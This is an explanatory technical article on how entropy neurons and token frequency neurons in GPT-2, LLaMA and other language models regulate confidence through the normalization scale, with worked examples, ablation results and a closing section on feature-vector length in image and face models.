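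LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it computes the scale, so extra length affects the scale only if it remains after that subtraction. A neuron that adds the same number to every entry therefore has no effect. LayerNorm also adds its learned shift β after rescaling, so the part of each logit that comes from β does not shrink. Suppose β contributes (0, 1, 0) to three logits and the hidden state contributes (4, 2, 0). The first token leads by 4 to 3. If the hidden state's contribution shrinks to a quarter, the second token leads by 1.5 to 1. The prediction can therefore change if β's contribution is large enough. In GPT-2 small, the change would tend to favour common tokens, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that β favours them.

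### How researchers found entropy neurons

A neuron in an MLP layer computes one number, its activation, from the hidden state. It multiplies a fixed output vector **w** by this number and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can only move the hidden state along one line. An output vector that counteracts the prediction *Paris* would have an unrelated effect in a sentence about cooking, whereas one in the ignored directions can weaken any prediction.

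In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed neurons of this kind while building a tool that displays how information flows through GPT-2. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts that it completes correctly. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the layer's 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but converting the vectors into probabilities with the final normalization and the unembedding gave distributions unusually close to uniform.

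Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they might add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream. They did not test this by changing the neurons' activations. A constant bias would also not let a model adjust its confidence to the context, because the activations would have to vary with the context.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a similar neuron by looking at the neurons with the largest weights in a version of GPT-2 medium. Weight decay constantly shrinks weights, so they expected neurons with large weights to be important. Most of these neurons responded mainly to the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights had a more even effect on the logits than any other neuron in the model. It was in the last layer, so it could affect only the current prediction, but its direct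 effect on that prediction was tiny.

Gurnee and colleagues then fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the number by which LayerNorm divides the hidden state. The entropy of the prediction rose, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They called the neuron an "entropy neuron".

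Another neuron, one layer earlier, had an output vector that pointed almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation reduced the LayerNorm divisor and made predictions more confident. A version of GPT-2 small had a pair of neurons whose output vectors were even closer to exact opposites.

The split into read and ignored parts explains how such a pair can work. Suppose the read part has length 5, and the ignored part also has length 5 and points along the entropy neuron's direction. The factor is then 0.71. It falls to 0.53 if the entropy neuron adds 3 to the ignored part, and rises to 0.93 if the opposite neuron subtracts 3 instead.

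But if the existing component is −5, adding 3 shortens the ignored part and raises confidence. This might explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised the entropy neuron's activation. They thought these cases suggested that the mechanism might be more complicated. They also cautioned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value doesn't show that the model uses that neuron to control confidence.

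### Which directions does the unembedding ignore?

Stolfo and colleagues explained where entropy neurons write and tested whether the normalization carries their effect. They started with the last layer of GPT-2 small and looked for neurons with long output vectors but little influence on which tokens the model favours. To measure this influence, they used the same approach as Gurnee and colleagues:

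$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(\mathbf{w})=\mathrm{Var}_i\left(\frac{\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{u}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{w}\|}\right)$$

This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine between the neuron's output vector and each token's output vector. Cosines of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 have a variance of about 0.042, while three cosines of 0.05 have a variance of zero. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

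However, the formula ignores differences in length between the tokens' output vectors. A neuron that has a cosine of 0.2 with every token's vector would score zero, but it would raise the logits of tokens with long vectors more than those of tokens with short ones. A low score is therefore more convincing if the cosines are also close to zero.

Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons in GPT-2 small with low LogitVar and long output vectors. They then applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding, which gives 768 perpendicular directions and a singular value for each. The singular value is the factor by which the unembedding stretches a vector in that direction.

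Suppose one direction has a singular value of 100. A component of 10 along it adds a vector of length 1,000 to the logits, which changes a typical logit by about 4.5 when there are 50,257 tokens (1,000/√50,257). If the singular value is 0.1, the same component changes a typical logit by only about 0.0045.

In GPT-2 small, the singular values of the unembedding drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The remaining dozen or so directions form the effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues found this surprising, because the unembedding has far more rows than the hidden state has entries and could use every direction. The output vectors of all six neurons lay almost entirely in this space.

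This suggests a way to find such neurons from the weights alone. Let *V*₀ be the matrix whose columns are the *k* directions with the smallest singular values. The share of a neuron's output length that lies in the null space is

$$\rho=\frac{\|V_0^\top\mathbf{w}\|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

Stolfo and colleagues used *k* = 12 for GPT-2 small and *k* = 40 for LLaMA2 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. A vector in a random direction would have a ρ of about 0.13 in the first model and 0.10 in the second. Because ρ is a ratio of lengths, a neuron with a ρ of 0.9 still has a component in the read part that is √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 times as long as its whole output vector. If the output vector is very long, this component can have a noticeable direct effect on the logits.

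### Freezing the normalization scale

A neuron's weights show what it could do, but the effect also depends on how its activation varies. Stolfo and colleagues therefore replaced a neuron's activation *a* at each token with its average ā, a procedure called mean ablation. This changes the last hidden state to

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(\bar{a}-a)\,\mathbf{w}$$

They measured the effect on the loss twice. The first time, they let the normalization recompute its divisor for the new hidden state. The second time, they kept the divisor from the original state. If *L*(**x**, *s*) is the loss when the normalization divides **x** by *s*, the total effect and the direct effect are

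$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|L(\mathbf{x},s_{\mathbf{x}})-L(\mathbf{x}',s_{\mathbf{x}'})\big|,\qquad \mathrm{DE}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|L(\mathbf{x},s_{\mathbf{x}})-L(\mathbf{x}',s_{\mathbf{x}})\big|$$

The absolute values prevent increases in loss at some tokens from cancelling decreases at others.

In the earlier example, the hidden state has read and ignored parts of equal length and logits of (2.83, 1.41, 0). Suppose the ignored part comes entirely from one neuron whose average activation is zero. Ablating the neuron removes the ignored part, so the divisor shrinks and the logits become (4, 2, 0). If the first token comes next, the loss falls from 0.26 to 0.14. If the second comes next, the loss rises from 1.68 to 2.14. If the divisor is frozen, the logits stay at (2.83, 1.41, 0) and the direct effect is zero whichever token comes next.

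An ordinary neuron writes mostly into the read part, so freezing the divisor should change the neuron's effect very little, unless its output is long enough to change the length of the hidden state considerably.

Stolfo and colleagues compared the six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct effect of the entropy neurons was much smaller than their total effect, and for some only a small fraction of it, while the two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the two measurements differ only in the number that the normalization divides each hidden state by.

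They summarized the result for each neuron as 1 − DE/TE, the fraction of the effect that depends on the change in the divisor. In GPT-2 small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest fractions. The value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because the direct effect and the effect through the divisor can have opposite signs. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 with the divisor frozen, and the change in the divisor lowers it by 0.2, the total effect is 0.1 and the formula gives −2.

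Changes in loss don't directly show that a neuron controls confidence. Stolfo and colleagues also ablated last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B on 4,000 tokens, and recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the model's top prediction changed. Ablating a group of neurons whose effect depended on the normalization changed the entropy but rarely the top prediction. The researchers acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, and that models probably have other ways of regulating confidence. They found one of these, the token frequency neuron, which changes the logits directly.

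### Why direct logit attribution misses these neurons

Direct logit attribution estimates how much each part of a model contributes to a logit. The residual stream is the sum of the parts' outputs, so we can multiply each output by the unembedding separately, using the divisor from the original run. Apart from constants such as β, these contributions add up to the model's logits.

In the example with the hidden state (3, 4, 5), the neuron added (0, 0, 5). The unembedding ignores the third entry, so the neuron's contribution to every logit is zero. But without the neuron, the hidden state would be (3, 4, 0) and every logit would be 41% larger. The attribution correctly breaks down the logits for a given divisor, but it leaves out the neuron's effect on the divisor.

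Ranking last-layer neurons by their contributions to the logits would therefore place entropy neurons near the bottom. Ablating a neuron and recomputing the prediction, including the normalization's divisor, avoids this problem.

### Evidence from other models

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in all seven models they examined. The normalization accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In the Pythia models and Gemma, most of the effect remained when the divisor was frozen, so these neurons also change the logits directly. The seventh model, GPT-2 medium, gave broadly consistent results.

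The mechanism appears in both GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and LLaMA2, which uses RMSNorm, so it doesn't depend on subtracting the mean. The researchers think differences in architecture and training may explain why its strength varies. They studied one possible cause, dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which could leave some directions almost unused.

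Two versions of Pythia 160M differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had smaller singular values, with the largest difference in about the ten smallest. This supports the idea that dropout enlarges the effective null space, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. The comparison also measured singular values, not neurons, so the claim that dropout produces more entropy neurons remains a hypothesis.

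Later studies confirm parts of the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated three such neurons in GPT-2 medium together. Entropy fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The ablation had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) repeated the frozen-scale test on features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. Removing some of the features that pointed into the effective null space changed the entropy much more than removing random features did, and one had an especially large effect. The change was smaller when the RMSNorm scale was frozen. Other features in the null space had almost no effect, so pointing into this space isn't enough to make a feature important for confidence. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a substantial part of the residual stream's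 length lies in this space.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) identified entropy neurons in five models, including two from the Llama and Mistral families that Stolfo and colleagues had not studied. They looked for neurons with both a low LogitVar and a high ρ.

| Model | Entries in hidden state | Directions counted as null space | Entropy neurons per 1,000 in last layer |
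|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 40 | 2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 48 | 1.1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 96 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 96 | 0.7 |

These figures depend partly on how many directions the researchers counted as the null space. For GPT-2 small, they counted 40, compared with 12 in the earlier study. They also selected as few neurons as possible, so the last column doesn't measure how common entropy neurons are in each model.

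In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had shorter output vectors than other neurons, unlike those in GPT-2, so Tighidet and colleagues stopped requiring long output vectors. A neuron with a short output vector can still add a lot of length if its activation is large. Llama 3 computes each activation as a product of two terms, one of which is proportional to its own set of weights. Doubling those weights and halving the output vector would leave the neuron's output unchanged, so the length of the output vector alone is a poor guide to a neuron's importance in such models.

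The study's ablations tested how the neurons affect copying from the context, but not whether freezing the normalization scale removes the effect. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the study therefore shows that neurons with the right kind of weights exist and influence the output, but not that they work mainly through the normalization.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain why models differ in confidence before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It identified entropy neurons by taking the 25% of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selecting the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The original and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

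This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the study compared weights, not activations. If post-training changes earlier layers, the same entropy neuron can receive different inputs and add a different amount of length. The selection method may also have missed relevant neurons. The study included Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model in which Tighidet and colleagues found entropy neurons with short output vectors.

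*INTRYGUE* (2026), which develops a way to estimate how uncertain a model's answers are, also selected last-layer neurons for their low LogitVar. Ablating 30 of them consistently lowered the entropy of answers to CoQA, a set of conversational questions, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. These results support the link between low-LogitVar neurons and confidence, but there was no frozen-scale test to show how much of the effect goes through the normalization.

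Nobody seems to have published a frozen-scale test of individual neurons in a model released in 2025 or 2026. The models with the clearest results are from 2023 or earlier and have at most 7 billion parameters. Testing a newer model with open weights would take little text, since Stolfo and colleagues used about 7,700 tokens for LLaMA2 7B. Qwen3 would be a good candidate, because Zhang and colleagues found that longer late-layer states in these models came with less confident predictions. Splitting the last hidden state into its read and ignored parts would show whether the extra length lies where it can lower confidence.

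## When do models use entropy neurons, and do they need them?

The best-studied entropy neuron slightly raises GPT-2 small's loss when the model is right and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. It becomes much more active when text repeats. GPT-2 models can do almost as well without such neurons. When researchers removed LayerNorm from these models, the entropy neurons stopped having any effect and average loss rose only slightly, although GPT-2 medium became overconfident. These findings concern confidence in the next token, which differs from confidence that an answer is true.

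### Hedging against confident errors

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and the first is correct 95% of the time and the second the other 5%. The loss is 0.01 when the first token comes next and 4.61 when the second does, or 0.24 on average. Changing the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05 raises the first loss to 0.05 but cuts the second to 3.00, so the average falls to 0.20. If the first token were correct 99.9% of the time, the same change would raise the average loss. Lowering the top probability therefore helps only a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

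Stolfo and colleagues looked for this pattern in neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small (neuron 11.2378). They clipped its activation, replacing any value above its average with the average. This slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly and raised it on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong. In one web text, the model was wrongly confident that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had the same two effects.

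### Repeated text

A language model can often predict repeated text with high confidence. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, then when A appears again, attention heads called induction heads attend to B and make the model more likely to predict it. This prediction is usually right, but the text can depart unpredictably from the earlier wording.

To study this case, Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text once. GPT-2 small's loss and entropy both dropped sharply in the second copy. The average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially, more than those of any other neurons in the last layer. The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident. Entropy was already low in the second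 copy, so a 70% cut there is a smaller absolute change than it would be in ordinary text.

Two of the other entropy neurons made the model more confident, since clipping them slightly raised the entropy. They presumably did this by cancelling length in the ignored directions.

The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 web passages that repeat a sequence of six tokens, clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Neuron 11.2870 is active mainly in the first few tokens of a repetition, when a model has less reason to be sure that the text will continue as before. For example, a second "Mr." may introduce a different person.

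### How induction heads affect the neurons

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the change in activation. They disabled a head by making it always attend to the first token of the text, as attention heads often do when inactive. Disabling the strongest induction head, in layer 5, lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 in repeated text from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two other induction heads as well brought it close to its level in the first copy, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect.

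To test whether the head's output carries information about which token to copy or only that the text is repeating, the researchers replaced it with its average over the second copy, which removes information about particular tokens. The activation fell only from 9 to about 8, so most of the effect comes from a general signal of repetition.

Adding the same average output in the first copy hardly raised the neurons' activations, so this signal isn't sufficient by itself. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads also seem to act mainly through later layers. Their direct contribution often lowered activations, even though their overall effect was to raise them.

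### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the unigram distribution, which is a reasonable guess when the context gives little help. In Pythia 410M, a model with public training text, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution.

They defined a frequency direction with one entry for each token in the vocabulary *V*:

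$$v_i=\log p(i)-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j}\log p(j)$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the token's share of the training text. For three tokens with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the direction is (0.83, 0.14, −0.96), in the space of logits rather than hidden states. Adding it to the logits multiplies each token's probability by *p*(*i*), and subtracting it divides by *p*(*i*). In both cases, softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

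To find neurons that work through this direction, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each last-layer neuron and then restored the logits' original component along **v**. If **l** is the vector of logits before the ablation and **l′** the vector after it, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{l}}=\mathbf{l}'+\frac{\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{l}'\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

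Suppose the frequency direction **v** is (1, 0, −1) and ablating a neuron adds (2, 1, 0) to the logits. The part of this change along **v** is (1, 0, −1). Removing it leaves (1, 1, 1), which raises every logit equally and so doesn't affect the probabilities. The neuron therefore affects the probabilities only through the part of the change along **v**.

Several neurons in Pythia 410M had much smaller effects on the loss after this correction. Stolfo and colleagues call these token frequency neurons and found others in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, where the direction accounted for up to about 60% of a neuron's effect. But in GPT-2 small, entropy neurons changed the distance from the unigram distribution considerably more than token frequency neurons did.

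The test doesn't fully separate the two mechanisms. The normalization recomputes its divisor after the ablation, and shrinking all the logits also shrinks their component along **v**. So an entropy neuron can appear to work partly through the frequency direction. Freezing the divisor as well would show how much of a neuron's effect is direct.

### Lowering confidence by suppressing common tokens

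Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M has an output with a negative component along the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Yet higher activations bring the prediction closer to the unigram distribution and make it less confident. This is surprising because one would expect a neuron that moves predictions towards the unigram distribution to favour common tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the model, which on average favours common tokens more than their frequency warrants. The first row of the table illustrates this with tokens that have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model assigns too high a probability to the most common token, and subtracting the frequency direction gives exactly the unigram distribution.

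| Original prediction | All logits halved | Frequency direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.28, 0.20, 0.52 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.91 |

Halving the logits, as an entropy neuron could do by adding length, has the same result in the first row. In the second row, where the model expects the rarest token, halving the logits still raises the entropy, from 0.80 to 1.02, but subtracting the frequency direction lowers it to 0.36. Unlike rescaling, which reduces confidence whichever token is most likely, suppressing common tokens reduces it only if a common token is most likely.

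In repeated text, the activation of 23.417 rose, but clipping it raised the entropy, so the neuron was now making the model more confident. Its effect on loss was also the opposite of 11.2378's in GPT-2 small. The neuron may be suppressing common words, which would strengthen the model's prediction when it is copying a fairly rare word. Comparing the neuron's effect on rare and common copied tokens would test this.

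Later studies searched for neurons that matter for rare tokens in particular. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) ablated last-layer neurons and measured the loss on uncommon English words. During training, a small group of neurons developed a large influence on these words, some boosting them and others suppressing them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) used a similar ablation but left out the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that the influential neurons are scattered across the layer. These studies select neurons by their effect on the loss, so an entropy neuron could qualify if it changes the model's confidence where rare tokens occur.

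### What happens without LayerNorm?

If entropy neurons work by changing the normalization's divisor, holding the divisor constant should disable them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* did this to all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation of each hidden state with a constant, the average standard deviation. With a constant divisor, the hidden states (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) from the earlier example give the same logits, because the unembedding ignores the third entry.

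Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model between replacements. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model by the same amount but kept its LayerNorm. The table shows the average loss on web text.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
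| GPT-2 medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where removing LayerNorm cost between 0.01 and 0.07. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

On a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three texts caused almost all of the increase. They contained tokens or combinations of tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some tokens reached the millions. A likely reason is that the model divides every hidden state by the same constant, so an unusually long hidden state can produce logits of any size.

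Removing LayerNorm also changed the lengths of hidden states. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's state normally reaches a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length of other tokens' states. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The researchers had added a penalty to keep lengths similar across positions, but the same change occurred without it.

### Did the models become overconfident?

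In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 after the removal. Calibration also got worse. A model is well calibrated if its predictions with a probability of 80%, for example, are correct 80% of the time, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy. It rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

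The three entropy neurons that stopped having any effect in GPT-2 medium kept their long output vectors, which still pointed into the effective null space. Their loss of effect supports the findings of the frozen-scale experiments, which used a different method. The fact that the vectors stayed long is only weak evidence that the neurons were still useful, because the fine-tuning was so short that weight decay, at the settings used for GPT-2 medium, could have shrunk them by at most about 0.3%.

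Losing the effect of entropy neurons doesn't explain everything that changed when LayerNorm was removed. In the copy of GPT-2 small that kept LayerNorm, ablating three entropy neurons lowered the entropy to that of the copy without LayerNorm, but the two copies' losses still differed by 0.06. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms contribute, and suggest that attention and MLP layers may work less well when the lengths of their inputs vary.

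The results for GPT-2 XL are also less clear. Its average entropy was 2.396 originally, 2.358 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.381 without LayerNorm. The version without LayerNorm was therefore less confident than the fine-tuned version that kept it, but its calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.025 compared with 0.022 for the other two versions. Ablating three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 XL changed its confidence in the opposite direction from the change in the smaller models.

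GPT-2 therefore doesn't need entropy neurons to predict text well on average, but the smaller models appear to rely on them for part of their calibration. All of these models were trained with LayerNorm, which was removed only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained without LayerNorm from the start would develop another way to lower its confidence.

### Copying from context

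Stolfo and colleagues' work on repeated text led Tighidet and colleagues to ask whether entropy neurons stop models from copying false statements. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the model can answer from the context (*Italy*), answer from its training (*France*) or give some other answer. They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and counted how many answers changed category. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

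The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the prompts that originally got each kind of answer, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | All answers that changed category | From another answer to the context | From training to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
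| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

There is little evidence that entropy neurons keep false statements in a prompt from overriding what a model has learned. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that these neurons suppress copying. In four of the five models, ablating them did change more answers to match the context than ablating random neurons, but most of those answers had previously matched neither the context nor what the model had learned. Only Mistral-7B showed a clear shift from learned facts to the context.

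The small numbers are expected from the rescaling mechanism, because the models always gave their most probable token and rescaling doesn't change which token that is. The few changes probably come from near-ties between tokens, or from the part of a neuron's output that the unembedding converts into logits.

The replacement value also matters a great deal. Setting the neurons in Llama-3-8B to unusually high activations instead of their averages changed the category of 99.5% of answers. Tests with such extreme values show how the neurons can affect a model, but not what they normally do.

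### Confidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often makes models more confident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning raised the average log probability of tokens in most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of a response's first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The fall came mainly from examples with high rewards.

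These changes needn't involve entropy neurons. Training could lengthen the part of the hidden state that the unembedding uses, or turn it towards the output vectors of particular tokens. This would fit the finding in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the entropy neurons' weights stay mostly the same.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) corrects overconfidence from outside the model. It learns a single temperature by comparing the fine-tuned model with its original version, which is usually better calibrated. Unlike an entropy neuron, a single temperature can't lower confidence more in repeated text than elsewhere.

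### Confidence in a token and confidence in an answer

A model asked for the capital of Australia might be confident that the answer is Canberra but split its probability between starting with "Canberra", "The" and "It", so its prediction of the first token has high entropy. If it instead starts to write "Sydney" and the tokenizer splits the word, it can predict the second half with near certainty even though the answer is wrong. An entropy neuron in the last layer acts on one of these token predictions at a time.

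The two kinds of confidence can still be related. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary next-token training also calibrates a model's confidence across answers with different meanings, if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. The theory predicts that reinforcement learning can break this calibration. Written-out reasoning can also break it, because the model may not be able to predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

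Other studies look for confidence in an answer elsewhere in the network. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of "value neurons" whose activations predict, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will be correct. Across four models and two sets of questions, these neurons had a higher average AUC than the log probability of the next token. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to predict from hidden states how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and separately steers the confidence the model states. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces exaggerated stated confidence to a compact set of components in the middle and late layers, at least 80% of which were shared between datasets.

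In multiple-choice tests, the next token can be the letter of the answer, so a model's confidence in the token is nearly the same as its confidence in the answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Joshi and colleagues that calibration on such tests improves in a model's late layers. Entropy neurons could contribute to this improvement, but so could any other late component that changes the logits. Only ablating the neurons during such a test would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

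## Does a longer feature vector mean a clearer or more familiar image?

The length of a feature vector before any normalization, called the feature norm, is often greater for clear or familiar images than for blurred or unfamiliar ones, but the strength and even the sign of this relation depend on the training loss and the images. In one face recognition model, longer vectors went with more useful images among poor photographs but with less useful images among good ones.

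### Why softmax lengthens the vectors of easy images

An image classifier computes its logits much as a language model does, with one weight vector per class in place of one per token. Without biases, multiplying the feature vector by a factor *s* therefore multiplies every logit by *s*. If *t* is the correct class, the loss becomes

$$L(s)=-s\,z_t+\log\sum_j e^{s z_j}$$

and its derivative at *s* = 1 is

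$$\frac{dL}{ds}=\sum_j p_j z_j-z_t$$

Lengthening the vector therefore lowers the loss if the correct class's logit is above the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This always holds when the correct class has the highest logit. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the weighted average is 1.58. If the first class is correct, doubling the vector's length cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. If the second is correct, doubling the length raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14, and a shorter vector would lower it.

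Lengthening the vector can reduce the loss even when the prediction is wrong. If the logits are (1, 0.9, 0) and the second class is correct, lengthening helps because that class's logit, 0.9, is above the probability-weighted average of 0.80.

Ambiguous images tend to get short vectors because any confident prediction would be wrong for some of them. Suppose a training set contains many nearly identical blurred photographs, of which 90% show person A and the rest show person B. The best difference between the two logits is then log 9, or about 2.2. If 99% show person A, the best difference is about 4.6, which requires a vector about twice as long in the same direction. If the photographs could show anybody, all the logits should be about equal, which a very short vector achieves. But a long vector can also produce equal logits if it points in a direction that has no effect on them, so softmax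 encourages short vectors for ambiguous images but doesn't require them.

### Early evidence from faces

In face verification, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Developers often train a network to classify the people in a training set, then compare the feature vectors of new faces by cosine similarity. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) argued in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* that such a network lowers its loss by lengthening the vectors of easy faces and neglecting the rare difficult ones.

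They tested this on IJB-A, a collection of faces in uncontrolled conditions, with a network trained with ordinary softmax. They grouped the templates (sets of images of one person) by vector length: under 90, 90 to 150, and over 150. Verification worked very poorly when both templates had short vectors and best when both had long ones. The system compared templates using only the cosine, which ignores length, so it discarded information about which comparisons were more reliable.

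Yu and Wei (2024), in *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition*, credit Ranjan and colleagues with discovering the link between vector length and face quality, but Ranjan and colleagues cite an earlier paper for it.

Their remedy was to give every vector the same length α during training, so that the network could no longer reduce its loss by lengthening easy faces. The choice of α matters because it limits the model's confidence. If the class weights have length 1 and α is also 1, all logits lie between −1 and 1, and no class can be more than 7.4 times as likely as another. With α = 1, accuracy on a standard test was only 86.37%. For *C* classes, they estimate that an average probability of *p* for the correct class requires at least

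$$\alpha=\log\frac{p\,(C-2)}{1-p}$$

For 1,000 people and a probability of 0.9, this gives 9.1. The formula assumes that the classes' directions are at least 90 degrees apart.

A later result appears to conflict with the link between length and quality. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) plotted 512 training images from a network trained with ordinary softmax and found that the loss was almost independent of length. However, a network may fit most of its training images well by the end of training, whereas Ranjan and colleagues tested new faces. The loss also depends directly on length, while the verification test used by Ranjan and colleagues depended only on angles.

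### Why length changes under a cosine loss

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that training with a loss based on cosine similarity changes a vector's length, even though the loss doesn't depend on it. Self-supervised learning uses no labels. A typical method makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it, and trains the network to give them similar vectors.

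Let **z** be the vector of one version, **y** that of the other, and φ the angle between them. A hat marks a vector scaled to length 1. The gradient of the loss −cos φ with respect to **z** is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}(-\cos\varphi)=-\frac{1}{\|\mathbf{z}\|}\big(\hat{\mathbf{y}}-\cos\varphi\;\hat{\mathbf{z}}\big),\qquad \text{with length }\frac{\sin\varphi}{\|\mathbf{z}\|}$$

The term in brackets is the part of **ŷ** perpendicular to **z**. The gradient has no component along **z** because moving along **z** doesn't change the angle between **z** and **ŷ**. The gradient's size is inversely proportional to the length of **z** because a sideways step of a given size turns a longer vector less.

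With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent gives, by Pythagoras,

$$\|\mathbf{z}'\|^2=\|\mathbf{z}\|^2+\frac{\eta^2\sin^2\varphi}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^2}$$

so the vector gets longer unless it already points directly towards or away from **y**. The table shows one step for two vectors that are both at right angles to their targets, with a learning rate of 1.

| Length before | Size of step | Angle turned | Length after |
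|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 14.0° | 2.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.6° | 4.01 |

Doubling the vector's length halves the step, and a step of a given size turns the longer vector about half as far, so the vector turns about a quarter as far in total. Losses that also push apart the vectors of different images have the same two properties.
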